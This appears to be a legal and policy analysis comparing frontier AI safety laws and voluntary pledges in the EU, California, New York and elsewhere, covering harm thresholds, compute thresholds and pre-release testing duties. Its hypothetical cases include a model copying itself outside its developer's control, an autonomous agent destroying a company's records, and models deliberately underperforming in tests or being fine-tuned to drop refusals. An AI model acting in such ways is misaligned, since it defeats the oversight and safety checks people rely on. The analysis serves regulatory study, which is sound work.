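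Four of the five current state bills have moved to a threshold of 50 casualties, according to CSIS. Only Michigan's, which is not close to passing, is still at 100. CSIS gives the thresholds as a range from 50 to 100, which makes the states look more divided than they are.

CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any current state law. On harms, it cites the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes a single death, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. But that definition determines what a company must report, while the states' definition of catastrophic risk determines what it must assess and manage. The states define reportable incidents separately, and a single injury can be enough if someone has lost control of a model.

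Fine compares the EU's "serious incident" with California's "critical safety incident", which is a closer match. She still finds the EU's term much broader, because it includes environmental damage and infringements of fundamental rights. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk also covers fundamental rights, but no state definition of catastrophic risk does. So CSIS's conclusion is sound, although its comparison exaggerates the gap in the number of victims required.

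### Three invented cases

Suppose a man uses a frontier model's expert help to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station. Thirty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the property damage is small. The state laws would not count this outcome, but they would if another 21 people had been seriously injured. A gas attack in a crowded place could easily injure more people than it killed, so a real attack with thirty deaths might well count.

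The developer could not have ignored chemical weapons beforehand on the grounds that an attack might kill only thirty people. A model that can help someone kill thirty people with a nerve agent can probably help someone kill sixty, and the definition covers that foreseeable risk. The numerical threshold excludes much more when officials apply it to a completed attack than when a developer applies it to a model's capabilities.

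EU rules set no fixed minimum level of harm. Companies that have signed the Code must assess chemical risks whatever the likely death toll. A company that has not signed might argue that a chemical attack killing thirty people in one city would not have a significant impact on the EU market. The Commission could reply that others with access to the model might repeat the attack, which seems the stronger argument.

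In the next case, an AI agent acting without human supervision breaks into a payments company and destroys its records, at a total cost of $1.5 billion. Whether this counts as a catastrophe under the state laws depends on what the total includes. If $600 million is a fall in the company's share price, only $900 million remains, and the attack doesn't count in California or New York. Lost sales and staff overtime might also be excluded, because they may not be damage to property. New York's earlier phrase, "rights in money or property", might have covered lost income more easily. SB 1047 would have counted the attack even at $900 million.

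In the final case, a model copies itself to a rented server outside its developer's control. Engineers find and delete the copy a day later. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Evading control is on the state laws' list, but the event falls far below both thresholds. The developer may still have had a catastrophic risk to manage if it was foreseeable that an escaped copy could kill more than fifty people. The initial assessment of foreseeability is largely up to the developer, and the harmless outcome does not settle the question.

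The EU and the Seoul ministers address a model's escape from human control more directly. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable effects, so the harm need not have happened. The EU's Code of Practice and the ministers' statement list loss of control or evasion of oversight as a risk in its own right.

The table shows how each definition applies to the three cases, assuming that the instrument covers the model and its developer and that the harm affects the EU. For the state texts, it shows whether the event as it happened meets the definition. The other instruments set no minimum for casualties or damage, so for them it shows whether the danger fits the wording.

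| Definition | Chemical release, 30 deaths | Autonomous cyberattack, $1.5 billion | Escape, no injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 | No, unless at least 21 others are seriously injured | Yes, if more than $1 billion is property loss | No, though the earlier risk may qualify |
| RAISE, June 2025 text | No, unless at least 70 others are seriously injured | Yes, if damages reach $1 billion | No |
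| SB 1047 (as CSIS describes it) | Unclear | Yes | Probably not |
| AI Act, systemic risk | Probably | Probably | Yes, if significant harm was foreseeable |
| Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | Yes, if the model lowered the barrier for a non-expert | Probably | Yes, if the model used deception or obfuscation |
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes, as "serious" harm | Yes, as "serious" harm | Yes, as a problem of control |
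| Seoul ministers | Yes, as help to a non-state actor | Unclear | Yes |
| Seoul company pledge | Each company decides | Each company decides | Each company decides |

The cyberattack is the easiest case for the American laws and the chemical release is the hardest, even though most people would probably consider thirty murders worse than an expensive loss of data. This is because the state laws apply the same casualty floor to every kind of incident. A legislature could instead treat any fatal CBRN attack as catastrophic and keep the numerical floor for other harms.

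### What a numerical floor leaves out

The requirement of a single incident creates the largest gap. Suppose five members of a group use the same model and the same instructions to carry out five chemical attacks in five cities over a month, each killing twenty people. One hundred people die, but no attack reaches the threshold of more than fifty deaths. The acts' definitions do not settle whether this is one incident or five. An attorney general could argue that a coordinated campaign is one incident, and a developer could reply that attacks on different dates are separate incidents.

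New York's June 2025 text would probably have covered the campaign, because it had no such requirement and its threshold was 100 "or more". New York's regulators might still clarify the term by rule, but in California a court or the legislature may have to do so.

It makes sense to limit which losses are counted together, because hundreds of millions of people may use a popular model, and small losses among them could add up to a billion dollars over a few years without anything resembling a catastrophe. Counting incidents together only when they share a cause, such as five attacks that relied on the same instructions, would cover those attacks without including every minor loss.

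Counting deaths and property damage also leaves out some severe harms. A rigged election or the exposure of a whole country's medical records might kill nobody and destroy no property, and damage to the open ocean may be hard to price as a loss to any owner. The EU definition can include such harms because it covers effects on public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. But there is a case for limiting a law on catastrophic risk to mass death and destruction.

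The acts set the financial threshold at a fixed billion dollars, so less destruction will meet it as prices rise. Reaching it also takes much more destruction in a poor country than in a rich one, so an attack that ruined a poor country's ports might not qualify even though similar damage in California would.

### What vague terms cost

A numerical threshold, even an imperfect one, helps developers decide which risks to assess. They can exclude dangers that could not plausibly harm more than fifty people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property, and spend their effort on the rest. The AI Act's general definition gives no figure, so a company has to decide for itself whether an impact is "significant", and the Commission may later disagree. Some companies may assess far more than the law requires out of caution, and others may assess too little and wait for the regulator to object.

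The Code's fixed list reduces this uncertainty for signatories, but not when they look for risks outside the list, and not for companies that have not signed. The uncertainty comes from using a definition that can cover the chemical attack with thirty deaths as well as harms the drafters did not think of.

Numerical thresholds still leave some ambiguity. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a company that has supported regulation, criticized the RAISE Act as "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions", according to the Reason Foundation. The bill already had exact casualty and damage figures at the time, but developers still had to work out what "materially enabled" and "unreasonable risk" meant. The current acts leave similar questions about what is foreseeable and material.

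Vague terms pose the least risk to developers in the voluntary texts, since nobody can fine them for misjudging a term. But they make it hard for anyone else to tell whether a company kept its promise. One signatory of the Seoul pledge could treat an attack that kills thirty people as a severe risk, while another could reserve the term for attacks that kill thousands. Both could release the same model and claim to have honored the pledge, and without an agreed definition, an outsider could not show that either was wrong.

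## Which models and developers are covered

The EU and the American states both determine which models are covered mainly by training compute. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the states', and the European Commission can also designate models below it. The states add a revenue test that exempts smaller developers from most duties. The voluntary texts either describe the models they cover in general terms or apply to the companies that sign them.

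### The EU's two thresholds

Under the AI Act, a model must first count as a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition has no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model should generally count if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters (the values adjusted during training) trained on a large dataset. However, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is too narrow to count, while an unusually versatile model may count even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

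The duties on systemic risk apply to models with high-impact capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Companies allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run starts. Notification can therefore come well before there is a finished model to test.

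The estimate only needs to be accurate to within 30 percent, in the provider's best judgment. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25.

A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model does not match the most advanced models, for example with benchmark results. The European Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so this argument should become easier to make for a model of a given size as the frontier advances. The provider cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still presents a risk that the provider has to manage. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

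The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111* lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets a scientific panel prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a reasoned alert. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months.

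Designation makes the EU's coverage much more flexible, but someone has to notice the model first. Until a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is designated, the European Commission does not expect its provider to notify it or carry out the systemic-risk duties. A small but dangerous model could be on sale for months before those duties applied.

### The executive order's biological threshold

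Executive Order 14110 set a general threshold of 10^26 operations for reporting to the federal government. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences.

These models learn patterns in genomes or proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text, and some can propose new sequences. A scientist might use one to design an enzyme, and a malicious expert might try to use one to alter a virus. Developers generally train them with far less compute than a leading chatbot, so the general threshold would not have covered them. Crossing the lower threshold would have brought a model to the government's attention, though it did not show that the model was dangerous.

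The three state laws use the order's general threshold but not its biological one, which lapsed with the order.

### Compute and revenue in state law

California and New York define a frontier developer as a person or company that trains, or starts to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most of the obligations in California's SB 53 apply only to large frontier developers. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

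CSIS writes that SB 53 covers only models whose developers also pass the revenue test. That is a mistake, because a frontier developer with less revenue must still:

- publish a basic report when it releases a frontier model, covering matters such as its intended uses, supported languages and restrictions
- report critical safety incidents to the state
- refrain from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers

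SB 53 exempts smaller frontier developers from most of its duties on catastrophic risk. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Gluck appears to read the law as requiring every frontier developer to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, but Mayer Brown (2025) assigns that duty to large developers alone. The civil penalties for failing to publish a document or report an incident also apply only to large developers, so smaller developers' reporting duties are weakly enforced.

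The revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. A start-up could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a model with more than 10^26 operations, yet have no duty under SB 53 to publish a safety framework because it had sold nothing for a year.

New York's law applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they are doing academic research. California's law has neither limit.

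### Voluntary texts without a threshold

The G7's Hiroshima code is for organizations developing the "most advanced" AI systems, and each organization decides whether its own systems qualify. An outsider would find it hard to prove that an organization was wrong to exclude itself.

The Seoul company pledge is clearer about which developers it covers because it lists its signatories, but each company still has to judge which of its models are at the frontier.

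### Estimating training compute

For a large language model that uses all its parameters to process each token (a word or part of a word), the European Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

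A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, to train. The table compares it with a larger general-purpose model and a biological model. All three are hypothetical.

| Model | Training compute | EU AI Act | Executive Order 14110, before its revocation | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
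| General-purpose, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Basic duties only, unless the Commission designates it | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| General-purpose, 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| Biological, 40 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 | Probably not a general-purpose model | Above the biological threshold | Below the threshold, and probably not a foundation model |

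Training the 400-billion-parameter model takes just over a third of the 10^26 operations needed for state law to cover it. To reach that threshold, its developer would have to nearly triple the training data, to about 42 trillion tokens.

Lowering the compute thresholds would not be enough to bring the biological model under the current EU or state laws, because the model is too specialized. It already exceeds the EU's 10^23 figure, but it generates biological sequences rather than language, images or video, and it performs a narrow range of tasks. The Commission cannot designate the model, because it can designate only general-purpose models. The state definitions similarly require broad training data and a wide range of tasks.

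The formula gives only the compute for the main training run. Providers in the EU must also count compute used for later work that improves the model before release, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected data). The 70-billion-parameter model would reach the systemic-risk threshold if its developer used another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP for such work.

A developer can instead calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips achieve. The guidelines give an example using Nvidia's H100 chip at half its peak speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days and 10^26 in nearly eight months.

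### Open weights and fine-tuning

Some developers release a model's weights, which are its main parameters, for anyone to download. In the EU, providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties and from appointing a European representative. The European Commission explains that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. That limit is sensible because a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are published, although publishing them makes the model easier to study. A model also does not qualify for the exemption if its license forbids commercial use or requires extra permission once a product has many users.

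California's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing a frontier model's weights counts as deployment.

The EU treats later changes to a model differently depending on who makes them. If the original provider trains a model further and sells it under a new name, the Commission considers it the same model, because both versions come from the same initial training run. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a version they release in late 2026 may still get the extra time if it comes from the same initial training run as one of those models.

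Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the compute used to train the original model. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the table, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

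Few modifications currently use that much compute, as the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines. The test suits a company that substantially rebuilds a model, but someone could train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that amount. The Commission justifies the test partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the original provider should consider smaller, more predictable modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

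California also counts later training toward the 10^26 threshold, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet it. A company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model would therefore not become a frontier developer.

### Distillation and internal use

Distillation means training one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. In the EU, the compute used to train the original model does not count toward the new model's total. The compute used to generate training data does count if the data are not public, even for examples the developer later discards.

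Suppose a company uses the 400-billion-parameter model to write 2 trillion tokens of private training data for a 30-billion-parameter model. Generating the data takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training the smaller model on it takes another 3.6 × 10^23. The total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although the larger model that the smaller one imitates is well above it. The systemic-risk duties would apply to the smaller model only if the Commission designated it.

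An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act expressly covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature removed the provision. CSIS suggests legislators probably realized that naming one technique would leave out others that produce small, powerful models. That was a reasonable objection, but the final act has no other provision for such models.

Developers may also use a powerful model internally without ever selling it. The EU's duties depend on placing a model on the market, which the European Commission interprets to include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights. The Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the exception for purely internal processes does not apply to models with systemic risk.

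It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a company uses only for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company might rely on this exclusion for a model that only its own scientists use. The Commission could reply that, in its view, a model's lifecycle and the duty to assess its systemic risks both begin when the main training run starts.

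State law is clearer because a developer's status depends on training a model rather than selling it. A large developer in California must assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state a summary every three months. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold doesn't have to do either. If it uses a model only internally, it also doesn't have to publish a release report, but it must still report critical safety incidents.

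### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Compute is useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before training a model. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act notes that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after its release. By then it is too late to decide whether the provider must test the model for weapons risks before releasing it. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one figure. Large training runs are expensive, so a high compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

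The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Some error is tolerable when a compute threshold decides only which models need a risk assessment. Such errors make developers spend time and money assessing harmless models above the threshold, but they may also leave dangerous models below it untested.

Better training methods make the second error more likely over time, because developers can reach the same capabilities with less compute. The EU's counting rules do not correct for this. A company may use a lot of compute on experiments to find a more efficient method, but it need not count that compute if the experiments contribute only through what its researchers learn. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it do more computation for each question, which adds nothing to training compute.

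CSIS cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million, as an example of an efficient model, but adds that the total cost of the work leading to it seems to have been much higher. R1 is therefore good evidence that the final stage of building a capable model can be cheap, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could build one cheaply from scratch.

To account for those earlier costs, Michigan's pending bill would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if its developer had spent more than $100 million on models over the previous year. This would include an efficient model from an established laboratory, but not one from a small company that had copied the laboratory's methods.

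When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that specialized models could become "equally or even more dangerous" than the large models the bill covered. He gave no example in the passage that CSIS quotes. Biological models are the most plausible case, because their usefulness depends heavily on specialized data. Newsom later signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 compute threshold and does not cover them.

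Regulators could change the thresholds, but efficiency gains are a reason both to raise and to lower them. Raising the EU threshold would exclude older models that are no longer near the frontier, while lowering it would cover more small, capable models. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary and to add benchmarks and other indicators. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold in the official text was still the original 10^25.

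Only California's legislature can change which developers SB 53 covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but legislators replaced that power with an annual report from the Department of Technology. The EU's combination of a compute threshold and designation is better suited to a field that changes quickly, if the Commission is willing to use both.

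Outsiders also can't easily tell which models exceed the thresholds. CSIS cites estimates from the research organization Epoch AI, which in May 2026 tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that California's law and the similar New York and Massachusetts texts would in practice cover only the three models above 10^26 FLOP and their two developers.

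That conclusion is unreliable because the list omits models whose compute outsiders cannot estimate. All three models date from 2025. The leading closed models of 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos, lack public compute estimates, so they could be above the threshold without appearing on the list.

Providers must report their estimates when they notify the Commission, so it should know more than the public does. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. New York will publish the names of large developers that have filed the ownership and contact details its law requires. California has no such list, so the public there will often depend on developers to disclose that the law applies to them.

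## What developers must do before release

The EU's Code of Practice requires a developer to hold back a covered model until the developer judges its risks acceptable. The three American state laws instead require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a worrying test result delays a release only if the framework requires a delay. Under almost all the texts, binding or voluntary, the developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

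### Article 55

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, covers evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Providers must evaluate a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. They must assess and mitigate risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so this duty begins before release. They must also secure the model's physical infrastructure as well as the model itself.

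Article 55 sets no limit on the risk that may remain after mitigation, and it doesn't expressly forbid releasing a dangerous model. A provider could claim to have mitigated a risk by halving it, and the Commission could reply that the remaining risk is still too high. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but no EU official has to approve a model before release. The Code of Practice provides much of the missing procedure for companies that have signed it.

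### A radiological risk under the Code of Practice

The Code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission, requires a signatory to have a safety framework before it releases a model that might, for example, help someone with little scientific training plan an attack with radioactive material. The company must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes the company's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and when the company expects to build a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

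Radiological weapons are on the Code's fixed list, so the company cannot dismiss them as irrelevant. It has to develop scenarios for how the harm might happen. One might involve a lone attacker with a small budget, and another an organized group that includes a trained physicist. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios but does not specify how many. The choice of scenarios matters because testers must be as skilled at getting the most out of a model as the attackers in the scenarios. If a company imagined only unskilled attackers, its tests could be too weak.

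The company next gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past incidents, interviews with experts and the abilities of competing models. Then it tests its model, using methods that are at least state of the art. The Code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools. Because these are examples, a company may use other methods if they suit the risk.

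The Code sets more demanding conditions for testing. Testers should, where appropriate, have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses every question about radiation gives them little evidence of what it can do. They must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They need expertise in the subject as well as in AI, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

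From all this, the company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may use numbers or a word such as "moderate". It also compares the model with the tiers in its framework. The Code leaves their content to the company, but for this risk they might be:

- Tier 1: the model helps no more than a search engine does
- Tier 2: the model significantly improves the plans of people with little training
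- Tier 3: with the model's help, most such people produce a plan that experts consider workable

If the model scores just below Tier 3, the company must apply a safety margin that allows for mistakes in testing, later improvements to the model, and users finding ways around the safeguards.

If the model reaches Tier 2, the framework requires safeguards. The company might filter the model's answers, give access only to vetted users, or train the model to refuse certain requests. These measures must withstand attempts to defeat them. They must also suit the way the company releases the model, because a filter on the company's servers doesn't affect a copy that someone has downloaded.

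Such safeguards also fail if someone steals the model's weights, so the company must protect unreleased weights against insiders and outside attackers. The Code describes the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It exempts a model from the security requirement if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download, since a thief would gain little.

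The company may release the model, or continue developing or using it, only if the company itself determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The Code allows companies to update their frameworks, but an update must include the reasons for the change and reach the AI Office within five business days. CSET's argument that defining tiers in advance stops companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release is therefore only partly right. A company can move its own limit, though it would find it hard to do so quietly. It must also justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, and the AI Office can dispute that justification. This is an improvement on practice before the Code, when assessments cited by CSET found acceptable risk thresholds "almost universally undefined" among frontier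 companies.

The AI Office should have a report on the model by the day of release. The report contains the company's reasons for accepting the risk, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company gives its reasons for accepting the risk in an interim report. The AI Office therefore might not learn why a company considers a model safe until the public starts to use it.

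If the company plans after release to connect the model to new tools in a way that materially undermines its case for safety, it must finish a new assessment before offering the change to customers.

The Code requires less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company doesn't have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its report, which spares it repeated work on minor models. However, the reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code appeared, provided that the company knows it well and has no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. That model need not have gone through the Code's process, so it may never have been tested to the Code's standard.

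### Frameworks under state law

SB 53 added section 22757.12 to the California Business and Professions Code, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The most relevant to radiological risk are how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards based on its assessments, and reviews those assessments and safeguards before deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the danger that a model will get around oversight during internal use.

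The statute requires developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not require a separate threshold for radiological weapons, a human uplift study, or safeguards of any given strength. A developer whose framework promises an uplift study with 200 participants before every release breaks the law by skipping the study, while one that promises only a short multiple-choice test only has to give the test. Developers that commit to more careful testing therefore take on more legal risk, which gives them an incentive to promise less.

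Before or at release, the developer must publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The system card that many developers already publish with a new model can serve as this report. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the redacted text for five years. Redacting details about radiological weapons is sensible, but it may leave readers with little more than the company's assurance that the risk is acceptable.

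California also prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would break the law if it found that its model gave substantial help with a radiological attack and then reported that it gave none. Releasing the model after reporting the finding honestly would be legal unless the developer's own framework ruled it out.

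Developers must review their frameworks every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for it within 30 days. The section does not require them to publish the change before acting on it, so a developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model, and publish the change and its reasons a few weeks later.

New York's wording is slightly stronger than California's. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A promise to use outside experts where appropriate might satisfy California, but it would hardly be detailed enough for New York. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the New York regulator's rules may also add reporting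 or publication requirements. It is less clear whether those rules could require a particular safeguard.

Under the final RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement about its ownership and contacts and paid its share of the regulator's costs. These conditions apply regardless of how dangerous the model is, so a developer with a dangerous model could meet them.

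Illinois's SB 315 has the same central duty to publish and follow a framework, with outside audits to come in 2028.

### The release ban New York removed

The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as quoted by Cooley. It also required them to adopt a safety and security protocol specifying protections against such harm, testing procedures, and the senior staff responsible for compliance.

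Under that text, if a developer released the radiological model after its tests had shown a serious danger, the attorney general could have argued that the risk was unreasonable, even if the developer's own framework permitted the release. A court would then have decided. The final act allows the same release if the developer's framework permits it and the developer reports its assessment honestly.

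When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she and legislative leaders had already agreed to amend it, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The Senate passed the replacement in January 2026 and the Assembly passed it in March (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026). Cooley describes the resulting act as focused, like California's, on transparency and reporting.

The ban's weakness was that the act did not define an unreasonable risk. When courts judge whether a doctor or carmaker acted reasonably, they can draw on long experience of what careful doctors and carmakers do. They had much less experience to draw on for frontier models, so a developer might have learned that a risk was unreasonable only by losing a case. The replacement removed that uncertainty, but it also removed the only limit on acceptable risk that developers did not set themselves.

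### Federal reporting, the Seoul pledge and the G7 code

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies building the most powerful models to tell the federal government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected. The companies also had to report the results of red-team tests and describe what they had done to improve safety.

The red-team results were supposed to come from tests that followed guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of "any" tests they had conducted on four subjects, so a company that had run none had nothing to report. The subjects were biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Radiological weapons were missing from this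 interim list, although they appear in section 3(k) of the same order.

The reports could have warned officials about a dangerous model before the public had access to it. But section 4.2 set no acceptable level of risk and gave officials no power to stop a release, so its value depended on what the government would do with the warning.

The companies that signed the Seoul pledge promised more, though the pledge is not legally binding. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close their models come to them. A company should explain how it chose its thresholds and take input from trusted parties, including its home government "as appropriate". It should continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold,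 the company has promised not to develop or deploy the model.

The pledge resembles the Code's rule on proceeding, but it is shorter and was written a year earlier. It does not require state-of-the-art tests or a safety margin, and no regulator receives the company's reasoning. A company that sets a high threshold could keep the pledge easily.

The G7's Hiroshima code recommends testing systems at several points in their life, particularly before release, with methods such as red-teaming. It also recommends that organizations address the risks they find, keep records that make their decisions traceable, and publish their risk-management policies. Its closest provision to a release ban advises against deploying systems that pose substantial risks to safety, but the code sets no thresholds, and each organization decides which risks are substantial.

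| Instrument | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Whether it forbids release |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Not specified; the Commission can dispute the provider's view | Not expressly |
| Code of Practice | The developer, with reasons given to the AI Office | Yes, if the developer finds the risk unacceptable |
| SB 53, final RAISE Act and SB 315 | The developer | Only where the developer's own framework does; New York also bars large developers without a current filing |
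| RAISE Act as signed in December 2025 | The statute, as a court interpreted it | Yes, if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Nobody | No |
| Seoul company pledge | The company, with outside input | Yes, above the company's own thresholds, but without legal force |
| G7 code | Each organization | It advises against deployment that poses substantial risks |

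### Disclosure and minimum standards

In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, argued that SB 53 would be "woefully inadequate" as a model for federal law. ARI called the act a good first step but objected that it sets no standard for the quality of safety work. A company could publish a framework saying, in effect, that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the subject unimportant. It could also abandon a promise by publishing a new version of the framework. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a substantial risk, even if the company found it in a model already in use.

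ARI compared this with the RAISE Act, which at the time required reasonable protections and banned unreasonably risky releases. New York has since removed the ban and adopted California's approach, so the criticism now applies to the RAISE Act too.

ARI's example of an empty framework is slightly too extreme. New York and California both define a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". An attorney general could argue that a page dismissing those risks contains no such protocols and so isn't a framework. A thin document with a few weak tests would be much harder to challenge, so a company that wanted to do little would surely write that instead. ARI is right about mitigation unless the company promises in its framework to act.

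Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores SB 53 against a set of principles for AI governance. It rates the act's alignment on safety as "vague", partly because the act does not prohibit any deployment, and on transparency as "partial". The scores are low partly because the principles also cover matters outside the act's purpose, such as intellectual property in training data. The analysis also describes SB 53 as requiring disclosure only of intentions, but large developers must publish summaries of their results as well. It is right that the vetoed SB 1047 contained stronger duties, including limits on deployment.

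The case for disclosure starts from a finding by both the California and New York legislatures that developers' voluntary reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. Standard disclosures let officials and independent experts compare companies and hold them to what they publish. Supporters of SB 53 saw it as a first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Newsom praised it in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states, but ARI quotes him as admitting elsewhere that it "does a little, not enough".

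The California Legislature stated in its findings that collective safety would depend not only on publication but also on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks. New York adopted nearly the same sentence. Neither legislature made taking such care a duty, which is the gap ARI identified. The experts Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 had also warned that transparency alone was insufficient, citing the tobacco industry's success in distorting public understanding.

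California and New York could have required competent testing without setting a numerical limit on dangerous capability. The Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations, a safety margin and a written justification, but lets the company define the tiers. A better defense of the state laws is that legislators could easily have written a bad standard, though this is only an argument against fixing the limit in a statute. A fixed limit might become outdated within a year, or encourage companies to pass one specified test and ignore other dangers.

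### The difficulty of measuring uplift

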